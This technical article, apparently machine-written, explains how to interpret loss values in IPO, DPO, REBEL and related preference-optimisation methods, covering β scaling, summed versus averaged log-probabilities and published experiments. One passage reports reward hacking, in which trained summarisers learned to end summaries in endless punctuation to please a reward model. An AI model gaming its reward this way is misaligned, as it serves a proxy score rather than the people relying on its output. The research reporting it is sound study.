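The form (βh − 1)², used by Tang and colleagues and in the Pythia experiments, has a target twice as large as that of Azar and colleagues for the same β. It equals 4(βh/2 − ½)², so β = 0.1 in this form corresponds to β = 0.05 in their notation. A developer who copies β from one paper into code that follows another can accidentally double or halve the target, and the loss would still fall smoothly.

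Dividing each logged loss by its starting value removes most of the confusion. At p = 0.75, the floor is 75% of the starting loss in all four forms. Multiplying the square root of the ratio by the target gives a typical residual in nats. For example, a loss of 0.16 in the form (βh − ½)² is 64% of the starting value, so with a target of 5 nats, the typical residual is 0.8 × 5 = 4 nats.

### Constants outside and inside the square

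Multiplying the whole loss by a constant doesn't move its minimum, and the Adam optimiser cancels most of the effect on the updates. But the constant matters when a developer combines two losses, which TRL weights equally by default. At the start of a run, the gradient of (h − 5)² with respect to h is 100 times as large as that of (βh − ½)². When combined with a supervised loss of ordinary size, the larger form may dominate training and the smaller one may hardly affect it.

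The gradient accumulation bug in version 4.46.1 of Hugging Face's training library introduced a constant of this kind. With eight accumulation steps, the logged loss of an IPO run would have started at 200 instead of 25.

Gradient accumulation can also distort a loss that averages over all tokens in a batch. If one small batch has 100 tokens and the next has 900, averaging their two mean losses gives each token in the first batch nine times as much weight as a token in the second. DPO and IPO average over pairs, so this error doesn't arise as long as each small batch has the same number of pairs, even if the software averages log-probabilities within each response. A supervised term added to the preference loss can still have the error.

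Multiplying h by a constant k inside the square changes what the model learns, because the minimum of (kh − 5)² is at h = 5/k. Averaging log-probabilities over tokens has this effect, with k equal to one divided by the response length.

### A target of 5 nats in total or per token

At β = 0.1, the IPO loss can be written as (h − 5)². For a pair in which both responses have 200 tokens, summing log-probabilities makes the target a gap of 5 nats in total, or 0.025 nats per token. Averaging them makes the target 5 nats per token, or 1,000 nats in total.

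| Total gap (nats) | IPO loss, summed | IPO loss, averaged | Remaining push, averaged IPO | Remaining push, ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 0 | 24.75 | 99.5% | 76% |
| 50 | 2,025 | 22.56 | 95% | 1.3% |
| 200 | 38,025 | 16 | 80% | almost 0% |
| 1,000 | 990,025 | 0 | 0% | almost 0% |

With averaged log-probabilities, the IPO loss is still close to 25 when the gap reaches 50 nats, and the gradient that widens the gap is still at 95% of its initial strength. In ordinary DPO, that gradient has almost vanished by then. IPO was designed to restrain the model more than DPO does, but with averaging it restrains the model much less.

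The model is also unlikely to reach the target without severe damage. The 200-token response from the earlier example had a log-probability of −139 under the reference model, so it can gain at most 139 nats. The rejected response would have to lose at least the remaining 861 nats, making each of its tokens at least about 74 times less probable on average.

Choosing a different β corrects the scale. The β for averages has to be the β for sums multiplied by the response length. For 200-token responses, β = 20 with averages gives the same target as β = 0.1 with sums.

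No single β can make the summed and averaged versions of IPO equivalent if the chosen and rejected responses differ in length. Suppose the log-probability of a 300-token chosen response has risen by 3 nats and that of a 100-token rejected response by 2 nats. The summed gap is +1, so the pair counts as correct. The averages are 0.01 and 0.02 nats per token, so the averaged gap is −0.01 and the pair counts as incorrect. The same model can therefore have a different reward accuracy under each version.

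The starting loss is the same for both versions, but you can tell them apart later in training if the log contains summed log-probabilities for a fixed set of held-out pairs. Suppose that, on average, the chosen responses have gained 10 nats since the start and the rejected ones have lost 40, a gap of 50. If the software uses sums, the IPO loss on these pairs must be at least (50 − 5)² = 2,025. If the logged loss is about 23, the software is averaging.

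### The correction in TRL

TRL's developers added the IPO loss in version 0.7.5 (*IPO & KTO & cDPO loss, DPOTrainer*) and corrected it in early 2024. According to the release notes for version 0.7.11 (*DPO important fixes*), they "fixed issues with respect to IPO loss" and the newest experiments gave consistent results. The notes don't describe the fault. On 11 March 2024, Argilla advised readers to use the development version of TRL for IPO because of a "discrepancy", which it didn't explain either.

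The best clue comes from Grinsztajn and colleagues, who note that the IPO paper doesn't discuss whether to average log-likelihoods but that TRL's version averages them, and who link to code change 1265. The changes listed for version 0.7.11 are numbered between 1176 and 1331, so this one is probably part of that release. The correction may therefore have replaced sums with averages, though neither the release notes nor Argilla confirms this.

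Switching from summed to averaged log-probabilities would make earlier and later experiments hard to compare, because the same β would set a target many times larger. Argilla mentions that Hugging Face compared DPO, IPO and a third method on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation. IPO did well with the Zephyr model but not with OpenHermes. Readers can interpret such results only if they know whether the log-probabilities were summed or averaged and what range of β was used.

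Hugging Face's current TRL documentation describes β in the "ipo" option as the regularisation parameter from the IPO paper, with a default of 0.1. It doesn't specify whether log-probabilities are summed or averaged. If the code still averages them, the default target for 200-token responses is 1,000 nats, as in the example above, and a much larger β would be a better choice.

TRL now also has a "sigmoid_norm" option, which is DPO with log-probabilities averaged over tokens. Its default β is also 0.1. With 200-token responses, a total gap of 50 nats gives a margin of 0.025 and a loss of 0.681, so the loss curve is nearly flat, as it is with a very small β. NVIDIA's NeMo-RL sums log-probabilities by default and the Allen Institute's trainer averages them, so a β taken from one may be wrong by a factor of several hundred in the other.

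### Trained models with sums and averages

Grinsztajn and colleagues, who worked at Cohere, compared both versions of DPO and IPO on Reddit summaries. They derive the averaged loss by replacing the probability of a response with the geometric mean of its token probabilities, solving the usual reward problem and then converting back. Rearranging their result shows what this changes:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=|y|\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}-\log Z\right)$$

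Here |y| is the number of tokens, R(y) is the reward and Z depends only on the prompt. In the averaged version, for a given reward, the log-probability of a response twice as long can move twice as many nats from the reference. In the summed version, how far it can move doesn't depend on length.

They trained Llama 2 7B for two epochs, or about 1,200 steps, with five values of β for each version. A reward model both labelled the training pairs and scored the generated summaries. The best values of β were:

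| Loss | Summed | Averaged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.1 | 3 | 30 |
| IPO | 0.01 | 0.3 | 30 |

The paper's main text gives the ratio as ten, but the values in its appendix give 30 for both losses. A ratio of 30 makes sense if a typical summary has around 30 tokens. The best IPO target is then 1/(2 × 0.01) = 50 nats per response with sums, and 1.67 nats per token, or about 50 nats per 30-token response, with averages. The tested values of β were about a factor of three apart, so this match is only approximate.

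With averaging, the reward rose more slowly than with summing, reached a higher peak and then settled at a similar level. The summaries were shorter at first but longer by the end of the second epoch. Some also ended in endless punctuation, which the researchers regard as reward hacking. They saw this with every method, but it was more pronounced with averaging, although the worst example they print, several lines of alternating question and exclamation marks, came from ordinary DPO. When they excluded the last half epoch, the averaged versions achieved higher rewards at a given length.

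Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO*, tested averaged DPO under the name LN-DPO. They trained Phi-3 Medium on one safety dataset and evaluated it on prompts from another, using a reward model as the judge. They compared LN-DPO with ordinary DPO and with SimPO, which averages log-probabilities but has no reference model. The table shows each method's best run, with the reported percentage differences converted to absolute values.

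| | DPO | LN-DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 119.8 | 100.8 | 92.4 |
| KL divergence from the starting model | 55.0 | 40.7 | 43.6 |
| Win rate against the starting model | 60.7% | 62.0% | 63.7% |

The best DPO and LN-DPO models were practically tied in direct comparison, but the LN-DPO model wrote shorter responses and stayed closer to the starting model. The methods differed more among less well-tuned runs, where DPO's performance dropped much faster. Ahrabian and colleagues conclude that LN-DPO is less sensitive to its settings, which matters to developers who can't run a broad search. Their experiments took about 86,000 GPU hours.

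The ranges of β may explain part of that result. Ahrabian and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 0.5 for DPO, a factor of 50, but only from 1 to 3.5 for LN-DPO. At around 120 tokens per response, the LN-DPO range is equivalent to roughly 0.008 to 0.03 with summed log-probabilities. The DPO runs thus included much stronger restraints, and many of those runs failed to improve on the starting model. The researchers widened each range until performance levelled off or became very erratic, but ranges of equal width would test robustness more fairly.

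### Whether averaging removes the effect of length

Researchers give somewhat different reasons for averaging. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) says the log-ratio tends to increase with length, which leads DPO to favour long responses. Ahrabian and colleagues make the more cautious claim that its variance increases with length.

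If the changes in individual tokens are unrelated, averaging overcorrects for response length. If each token's log-ratio has a standard deviation of 0.5, the summed log-ratio has a standard deviation of 5 for a 100-token response and 10 for a 400-token one. After averaging, these become 0.05 and 0.025, so the shorter response now varies more. Averaging makes the two standard deviations equal only if all tokens in a response shift by a similar amount in the same direction.

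The data can also contain a length bias that no normalisation removes. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) uses averaged DPO with β = 0.5 because a model could otherwise have told preferred from rejected responses by length alone in 447 pairs about writing style. Averaging stops a response from getting a larger log-ratio merely because it has more tokens, but the model can still learn to end its answers early if the preferred responses are usually shorter.

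### Final losses of different methods

Loss scale differs even more between methods. In *Less Data, Better Alignment*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral-7B-Instruct in eight ways and reported the final training loss and benchmark scores for each. Before this training, the model scored 7.41 on MT-Bench.

| Method | Final loss | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.150 | 6.71 |
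| SimPO | 1.046 | 7.23 |
| DPO | 0.473 | 7.08 |
| KTO | 0.441 | 7.25 |
| ORPO | 0.413 | 7.42 |
| SPPO | 0.385 | 7.28 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.362 | 7.35 |
| DMAPO | 0.037 | 7.50 |

Lower losses go with higher scores here, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but this isn't strong evidence that the loss predicts quality because the losses are in different units. KTO learns from single responses labelled good or bad, and its loss as Yao and colleagues define it starts at 0.5 and can't exceed 1. SimPO subtracts a required margin γ before applying the logistic loss. If the model gives both responses the same average log-probability, SimPO's loss is 0.97 at γ = 0.5 and 1.78 at γ = 1.6, so a final loss of 1.046 may be a clear improvement on the starting loss.

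An IPO run with its loss written as (h − 5)² would probably have had the highest loss in the table, and rewriting the loss as (βh − ½)² could have moved the run near the bottom without changing the model. The correlation therefore depends on arbitrary choices of scale. SimPO also scored higher than DPO despite having more than twice the loss.

Most of the methods lowered the MT-Bench score even though they reduced their loss. DPO's loss fell from 0.693 to 0.473 while its score dropped from 7.41 to 7.08, but its accuracy at following checkable instructions rose from 52.7% to 54.9%.

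DMAPO has the same loss function as KTO, so its loss of 0.037 and KTO's 0.441 are in the same units. The difference comes from the data. Yao and colleagues had the model generate 54,236 responses, scored them with three evaluators and kept the 1,871 that all three rated clearly good or clearly bad. The good responses averaged 9.23 out of 10 and the bad ones 2.42, which makes them easy to tell apart. KTO trained on 20,000 unfiltered examples, which should produce a much higher loss. Yao and colleagues warn that DMAPO's low loss doesn't show that the model generalises. To compare the two models by loss, a developer would have to compute it for both on the same held-out examples.

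## The regression residual in REBEL

Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024) proposed REBEL as a simpler replacement for PPO. REBEL's target for each pair's log-ratio gap is proportional to the difference between the two responses' rewards, whereas IPO uses the same target for every pair, even when the responses are almost equally good. The REBEL loss is the mean squared error (MSE) when the model's own probabilities are used to predict reward differences. To interpret it, a developer also needs to know the loss at the start of the iteration.

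### One iteration

For each prompt in a batch, the current model π_t generates two responses, y and y′, and a reward model scores both. The optimiser then adjusts the model to minimise the average of

$$L=\Big(\tfrac1\eta\,h_t-\big[r(y)-r(y')\big]\Big)^2$$

Here h_t is the log-ratio gap between y and y′, measured against π_t. Gao and colleagues call η a learning rate, but it corresponds to 1/β and is separate from the optimiser's learning rate. The fitted model then generates the next batch of responses and becomes the new reference, so the gap resets to zero.

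Suppose η = 1 and the two responses score 3 and 1, so the target gap is 2 nats. If training raises the log-probability of the first response by 0.8 and lowers that of the second by 0.7, the gap is 1.5, the residual is −0.5, and the loss on this pair has fallen from 4 to 0.25.

REBEL doesn't need to label the responses in a pair as chosen and rejected, because swapping them changes the sign of both the gap and the reward difference. If both responses score the same, the target is zero and the pair initially has no gradient. DPO would still push them apart, in favour of whichever was labelled as chosen.

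### Where the target comes from

Each iteration aims at the model π* that maximises the average reward minus 1/η times the KL divergence from π_t. This is the objective behind DPO, with π_t as the reference and 1/η in place of β, so π*(y) = π_t(y)e^(ηr(y))/Z. As in DPO, Z depends only on the prompt and cancels between the two responses:

$$\frac1\eta\left[\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_t(y)}-\log\frac{\pi^*(y')}{\pi_t(y')}\right]=r(y)-r(y')$$

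The left side is h_t/η for the ideal model, so REBEL's loss is the squared difference between the two sides of this equation. If the residual were zero for every possible pair, the model would be exactly π*.

Unlike DPO and IPO, REBEL has no noise floor from disagreement between annotators. A reward model normally gives the same text the same score each time, so a sufficiently flexible network could in principle bring the loss to zero without memorising anything. The annotators' disagreements and mistakes still affect training through the reward model's scores.

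### The starting loss and the fitted share

At the start of each iteration the gap is zero, so the MSE equals the mean squared reward difference. If the current model generated both responses independently, this is also twice the variance of the reward within a prompt:

$$\text{MSE}_0=\mathbb E\big[(r(y)-r(y'))^2\big]=2\,\mathbb E_x\big[\operatorname{Var}(r\mid x)\big]$$

The starting loss therefore has no universal value like DPO's 0.693. It depends on the scale of the reward model and on how much the model's responses to one prompt differ in quality. A more informative number is the fitted share:

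$$\text{fitted share}=1-\frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{MSE}_0}$$

If the MSE falls from 4.0 to 1.0 within an iteration, the fitted share is 75%. The typical reward difference was 2 points, and the typical error in predicting it is now 1 point. A fitted share of 75% can also mean every gap is halfway to its target, since halving a residual divides its square by four. A negative share means the model has moved in the wrong direction or far past the target.

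Multiplying all rewards by 10 multiplies every squared difference by 100. Dividing η by 10 at the same time keeps the target gaps the same. The same model's MSE then starts at 400 and ends at 100, and the fitted share is still 75%.

If rewards are multiplied by ten and η stays the same, the target gaps also become ten times as large. The earlier pair, with rewards of 3 and 1, has a reward difference of 2 and a gap of 1, so its fitted share is 75%. With rewards of 30 and 10, the same gap leaves a residual of 19 out of 20, and the fitted share is under 10%. A developer who swaps reward models without adjusting η therefore changes how far the model must move to fit the rewards.

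### What the experiments found

Gao and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using 512 prompts per batch, four passes over each batch and η = 1. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human ones on 600 test posts. The table shows averages over three seeds for the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Win rate | Reward-model score | KL divergence from the starting model |
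|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.2% | −0.38 | |
| DPO | 53.7% | 2.40 | 64.3 |
| Iterative DPO | 63.1% | 2.37 | 28.1 |
| PPO | 67.4% | 2.37 | 27.2 |
| REBEL | 70.2% | 2.44 | 29.0 |

Iterative DPO is the fairest comparison for REBEL's loss function. Like REBEL, it generates new pairs and updates its reference at every iteration, but it uses only the sign of the reward difference. REBEL's lead of 7.1 points suggests that the size of the difference contains useful information. The lead was 7.9 points at 1.4 billion parameters. At 6.9 billion, REBEL's 78.1% was about the same as the figures reported in other papers for PPO (77.6%) and a simpler reinforcement-learning method (77.9%).

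In a chat experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated five responses to every prompt in UltraFeedback. REBEL trained the model on the best and worst of the five, then repeated this twice with new responses. DPO used the same pairs as REBEL's first iteration.

| | AlpacaEval 2 win rate, corrected for length | Arena-Hard | η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.9% | 22.3 | |
| DPO | 44.9% | 34.0 | |
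| REBEL, iteration 1 | 48.3% | 34.5 | 1,000,000 |
| REBEL, iteration 2 | 50.0% | 30.4 | 10,000 |
| REBEL, iteration 3 | 49.7% | 30.0 | 100 |

The later iterations lowered the model's score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, but barely changed its AlpacaEval win rate. Gao and colleagues conjecture that the model was overfitting the training prompts.

The values of η are surprising, because the paper recommends starting with η = 1 and says it worked best in all the experiments. The scale of the rewards partly explains them. This experiment used ArmoRM, a reward model whose average scores in later experiments by another group were between 0.12 and 0.20. If the best and worst responses differ by 0.02, the target gap is 20,000 nats in the first iteration, 200 in the second and 2 in the third. Even if the first iteration produced a gap of 100 nats, which would already be large,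 its fitted share would be only 1%, so the iteration that brought most of the improvement probably left its residual almost unchanged.

REBEL also trained an image generator to produce pictures that an aesthetic scoring model rates highly. The scores rose faster at first than with a PPO-style method and ended at a similar level.

### The published residual curve

Gao and colleagues plot the raw and smoothed loss of the 6.9B summarisation run. They describe the MSE as relatively low, given that most rewards were between −10 and 10, and cite the curve as evidence that the model can fit reward differences well.

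The range of rewards is the wrong scale for judging the MSE, because it includes differences between prompts, which cancel within a pair. If the two rewards in a pair were independent and spread evenly from −10 to 10, the starting MSE would be 67, and an MSE of 1 would mean that the model had removed 98.5% of the starting error. If two summaries of the same post typically differ by 1 point, the starting MSE is 1, and an MSE of 1 means that the model has fitted nothing. The second case is closer to the paper's set-up, which lists a sampling temperature of 0.1. If that temperature also applied during training, two summaries of the same post would be very similar.

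The four passes over each batch also make the curve harder to interpret. For the 2.8B model, the paper mentions both 2,000 steps and 8,000 gradient updates, which suggests one update per pass. The loss on the first pass would then be exactly the starting MSE, and the loss on the other three would measure the fit on pairs the model had just trained on. If the 6.9B run worked the same way, its logged loss never measured the fit on fresh pairs. Logging the passes separately would at least give the fitted share on training pairs.

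The curve can also fall because the targets shrink. In the summarisation runs, the reward included a penalty for moving away from the initial model π₀:

$$r(y)=\text{RM}(y)-0.05\,\log\frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Training stops changing the model when all responses to a prompt have the same penalised reward. This happens when π is proportional to π₀e^(RM/0.05), where RM is the reward model's score. Every reward difference is then zero, and so is the starting MSE. A falling loss over many iterations can therefore mean that the run is converging, even if the fitted share within each iteration never improves.

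This final model doesn't depend on η, which should affect only how quickly the run reaches it. Yet on the 2.8B model, η = 0.3, 0.7, 1 and 2 gave win rates of 55.5%, 59.9%, 70.2% and 62.5%, so at least some of these runs had probably not converged.

### From regression error to policy quality

Gao and colleagues prove that a small residual implies a high reward, under two conditions. The first is that the expected squared residual is at most ε in every iteration, measured on fresh prompts and responses from the same distribution as the training data. The second is coverage. Let π* now stand for any model one would like to compete with, and let μ be the distribution that supplies the second response in each pair, which in most of the experiments is the current model. The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between their probabilities for any response:

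$$C=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}$$

If π* produces a response that μ never does, C is infinite and the theorem says nothing about π*. Otherwise, at least one of the models from T iterations satisfies

$$\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[r]-\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[r]\;\le\;2A\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal Y|}{T}}+\sqrt{10\,C\,\varepsilon}$$

A bounds how far a response's fitted reward can be from the current model's average, and |𝒴| is the number of possible responses. The first term shrinks with more iterations, but the second doesn't because it comes from the regression error.

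With C = 10 and ε = 1, the second term is 10 reward points. Reducing it to 1 point requires ε = 0.01. Coverage is the harder condition to meet for language models. In the teaching log from the DPO exercise, a typical chosen response became about 10,000 times as probable as it was at the start. A competitor that differs this much from μ has a C of at least 10,000, so even ε = 0.0001 leaves the second term at 3.2 points.

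The first term is also large in practice. With 53-token summaries and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, ln|𝒴| is 573. After 2,000 iterations the term is 1.07A, or nearly 11 points if A is 10. The proof starts from a model that assigns every response equal probability, but a pretrained model starts much closer to a good policy. With a suitable η, the proof permits replacing ln|𝒴| with the KL divergence between π* and the initial model. If that divergence is 30 nats, the term falls to about 2.4 points.

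The theorem is more useful as an account of what can go wrong than as a numerical guarantee. The model can fall short because it has had too few iterations, it fits the rewards badly, or the sampled responses don't include good ones. The theorem also doesn't identify which of the T models performs well.

### Errors in the reward model

Both sides of the inequality use the reward r that the policy was trained on. If the reward model overrates a response, the target contains the same mistake, and a perfect fit reproduces it. The residual therefore measures only agreement with the reward model.

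The optimum also magnifies the reward model's errors. Suppose two responses are equally good, but the reward model overrates one by 3 points. With η = 1, a perfectly fitted iteration multiplies the overrated response's probability relative to the other by e³, or about 20. With the penalty of 0.05, the run stops only when this ratio has grown by a factor of e⁶⁰, or about 10²⁶. In the summarisation table, DPO and PPO have nearly the same reward-model score, but their win rates under GPT-4 differ by 14 points, so the score misses much of what affected GPT-4's judgements.

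### Four patterns in the residual

The explanations in the next table follow from the loss and the theorem. The REBEL experiments provide only indirect evidence for them.

| Pattern | Explanation derived from the loss | Observed in the REBEL experiments? |
|---|---|---|
| Flat from the start | η is far too large, the optimiser's learning rate is too low, or the model can't predict the rewards | No curve, but the settings of the first Llama-3 iteration imply it |
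| Low on training pairs, high on fresh ones | memorisation | Not measured; the falling Arena-Hard score would fit |
| Rising across iterations | larger reward differences or a worse fit | No |
| Near zero while the win rate falls | errors in the reward model, or responses that have become alike | No; reward and quality have diverged under other algorithms |

When the residual is flat within an iteration, the log-ratio gap helps distinguish the possible causes. If the gap is growing but the fitted share stays near zero, the target is too far away and η should probably be smaller. As the Llama-3 run suggests, such a run can still improve the model, but the residual no longer limits how far the model moves. If the gap itself stays near zero, the learning rate may be too low. The rewards may also depend on something the model can't learn from a few examples, in which case its gaps may grow but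 have the wrong sign as often as the right one. A level curve across iterations is normal, because each iteration starts with new pairs and a gap of zero.

To detect memorisation, a developer can hold out some prompts from each batch, let π_t generate and score responses to them, and compute the residual after the fit. The theorem calls this quantity ε. The responses must come from π_t because the new model's responses follow a different distribution. If the MSE falls from 4.0 to 0.4 on the training pairs but only to 3.2 on the held-out pairs, the fitted share is 90% on the training pairs and 20% on the held-out ones. If the residuals are roughly normal, the MSE has a standard error of about 20% with 50 pairs and 6% with 512, so averaging over several batches helps.

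A residual that rises across iterations can mean either that the fit has become worse or that the rewards have become more spread out, and the starting MSE helps distinguish the two. Suppose the loss falls from 4.0 to 1.0 in an early iteration. If it falls from 8.0 to 2.0 in a later one, the fitted share is still 75% and only the spread of the rewards has increased. If it instead falls from 4.0 to 2.0, the fitted share has dropped to 50%, so the fit has become worse.

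Truncated responses alone can widen the spread. In the summarisation runs, a summary that did not end within the length limit received a fixed reward of −1. If complete summaries score about 2.4, a pair with one truncated summary has a squared difference of 11.6. When one summary in ten is truncated, 18% of pairs have exactly one truncated summary, which adds about 2.1 to the starting MSE. The model could fit much of that difference by learning to end its summaries within the limit.

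A residual near zero is the hardest pattern to interpret. It can mean that the policy closely fits a reward model that no longer tracks quality. It also occurs when the policy gives almost the same answer every time. Two identical responses have no difference in actual or predicted reward, so their residual is zero however bad the answer is. This case can be recognised from the starting MSE, which is also near zero. Detecting a reward model that no longer tracks quality requires judging the responses without using it.

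### A robust version

People who use a model may have different preferences from those who supplied its training data. To prepare for this, *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) replaces REBEL's average loss with the highest average loss over a set of distributions close to the training data. Sahu and Wells define closeness in three ways, each of which changes the algorithm differently. One adds a penalty on the gradient, another weights the training pairs unequally, and the third solves an extra one-dimensional problem at each update.

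A logged robust loss therefore differs from an ordinary MSE because, in a typical weighting scheme, a pair's weight grows exponentially with its loss. For four pairs with squared residuals of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the MSE is 2. With weights proportional to e^(loss/2), the fourth pair has 71% of the weight and the weighted average is 3.8. A developer who wants the fitted share should also log the unweighted residual.

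Their theory concerns the error in the model's parameters, under the assumption that rewards and log-probabilities are linear in known features of the text. In that setting the link to REBEL's residual is direct. If θ* is the best parameter vector and λ measures how well the pairs cover all directions in feature space, then

$$\|\theta-\theta^*\|^2\le\frac{\eta^2}{\lambda}\,\big(\text{MSE}(\theta)-\text{MSE}(\theta^*)\big)$$

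When coverage is poor, λ is small, and the parameter error can be large even if the residual is small. The squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, whereas the logistic loss flattens as margins grow, so the corresponding guarantees for DPO are weaker. Sahu and Wells prove that the squared parameter error of their robust versions shrinks in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of parameters and n the number of pairs. They also report better results than earlier robust methods on three alignment tasks with shifted preferences.

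### Regression on single responses

REBEL needs two responses per prompt to cancel Z. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, avoid this by changing the reward so that Z is known. Their method, QRPO, replaces a response's reward with its quantile q, the share of the reference model's responses to that prompt that score no higher. For responses from the reference model, q is spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the original reward, which gives

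$$Z=\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1),\qquad L=\Big(q-\beta\log Z-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big)^2$$

A response's target log-ratio is (q − β log Z)/β, which is positive only if q exceeds β log Z, a high threshold. If the quantiles are exact, the loss of a QRPO run on the reference model's own responses starts at 1/12 + (β log Z − ½)².

| β | Threshold for q | Starting loss | Target log-ratio at q = 0.91 | Target log-ratio at q = 0.45 |
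|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.156 | +1.4 | −3.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.289 | −4.4 | −50 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.326 | −83 | −543 |

The quantiles 0.91 and 0.45 are the averages for chosen and rejected responses in one of the preference datasets. According to the targets, chosen responses should become more probable at β = 0.1 and less probable at smaller values, and Matrenok and colleagues observed this. At β = 0.1 the chosen log-ratio dipped below zero before it rose. In QRPO, then, minimising the loss can require the probability of good responses to fall.

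Estimating q from a few reference responses adds noise. With n responses per prompt, the expected loss on the reference model's responses can't fall below 1/(6n) without memorisation. Matrenok and colleagues used three on UltraFeedback, which puts the floor at 0.056. At β = 0.1 the starting loss rises to 0.212, so a perfect model would have a fitted share of 74%.

Their best chat results came at β = 0.0003, where the targets are hundreds of nats away for most responses. They also report that runs with a small β improved rapidly and later deteriorated sharply. They attribute the deterioration to probability moving to responses outside the data, which the loss does not control. So a run can pass its best point while most of its residual remains.

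Matrenok and colleagues also ran REBEL for a single iteration with a fixed reference, after a search of the same size for each method. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates.

| Model and training data | DPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 47.7% | 46.3% | 50.6% |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 39.4% | 39.5% | 49.8% |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 42.1% | 40.7% | 44.4% |
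| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8% | 31.5% | 38.8% |

Here REBEL had no advantage over DPO. Its lead in the original summarisation experiments may depend on generating new responses at every iteration, or on the reward model and tuning.

### Learning the normalising constant

A third approach lets the network estimate the constant itself. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, apply it to maths problems, where a program checks the final answer. The residual of a response is

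$$E(y)=V(x)-\frac{r(y)}{\beta}+\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

V(x) is the log-sum-exp of the model's first-token logits, and it equals log Z at the optimum. For two responses to the same prompt, subtracting one residual from the other cancels V and leaves REBEL's residual divided by β.

The raw loss can look alarmingly high. Yuan and colleagues used β = 0.002, so if a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the term r/β is 500 or 0. With V = 20 and half the answers correct, the loss starts at 115,400. The loss can also fall without the model learning anything, because adding a positive constant to all logits raises V but leaves every probability the same. If V rises to 250 in this way, the loss drops to 62,500 and the fitted share is 46%, even though the model behaves exactly as before.

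Yuan and colleagues prove a guarantee similar to REBEL's. It multiplies the regression error by β², which undoes the effect of dividing the reward by β, and its coverage condition uses the average probability ratio instead of the maximum. Their main training plots show reward and accuracy. With four responses per problem, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with their method solved 30.5% of the problems in a 2024 competition, compared with 28.9% when trained with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method.

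*Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (Li, 2026) subtracts from each residual the average residual of the other responses to the same prompt. This removes V, and with two responses it gives the same difference as REBEL. Li keeps a small weight on the original loss to prevent drift. On an arithmetic puzzle, the change made gradients less variable and raised the accuracy of responses generated during training from 61% to 73%. The success rate with one attempt per test problem rose only from 55% to 56%, while the rate with 16 attempts rose from 74% to 84%.
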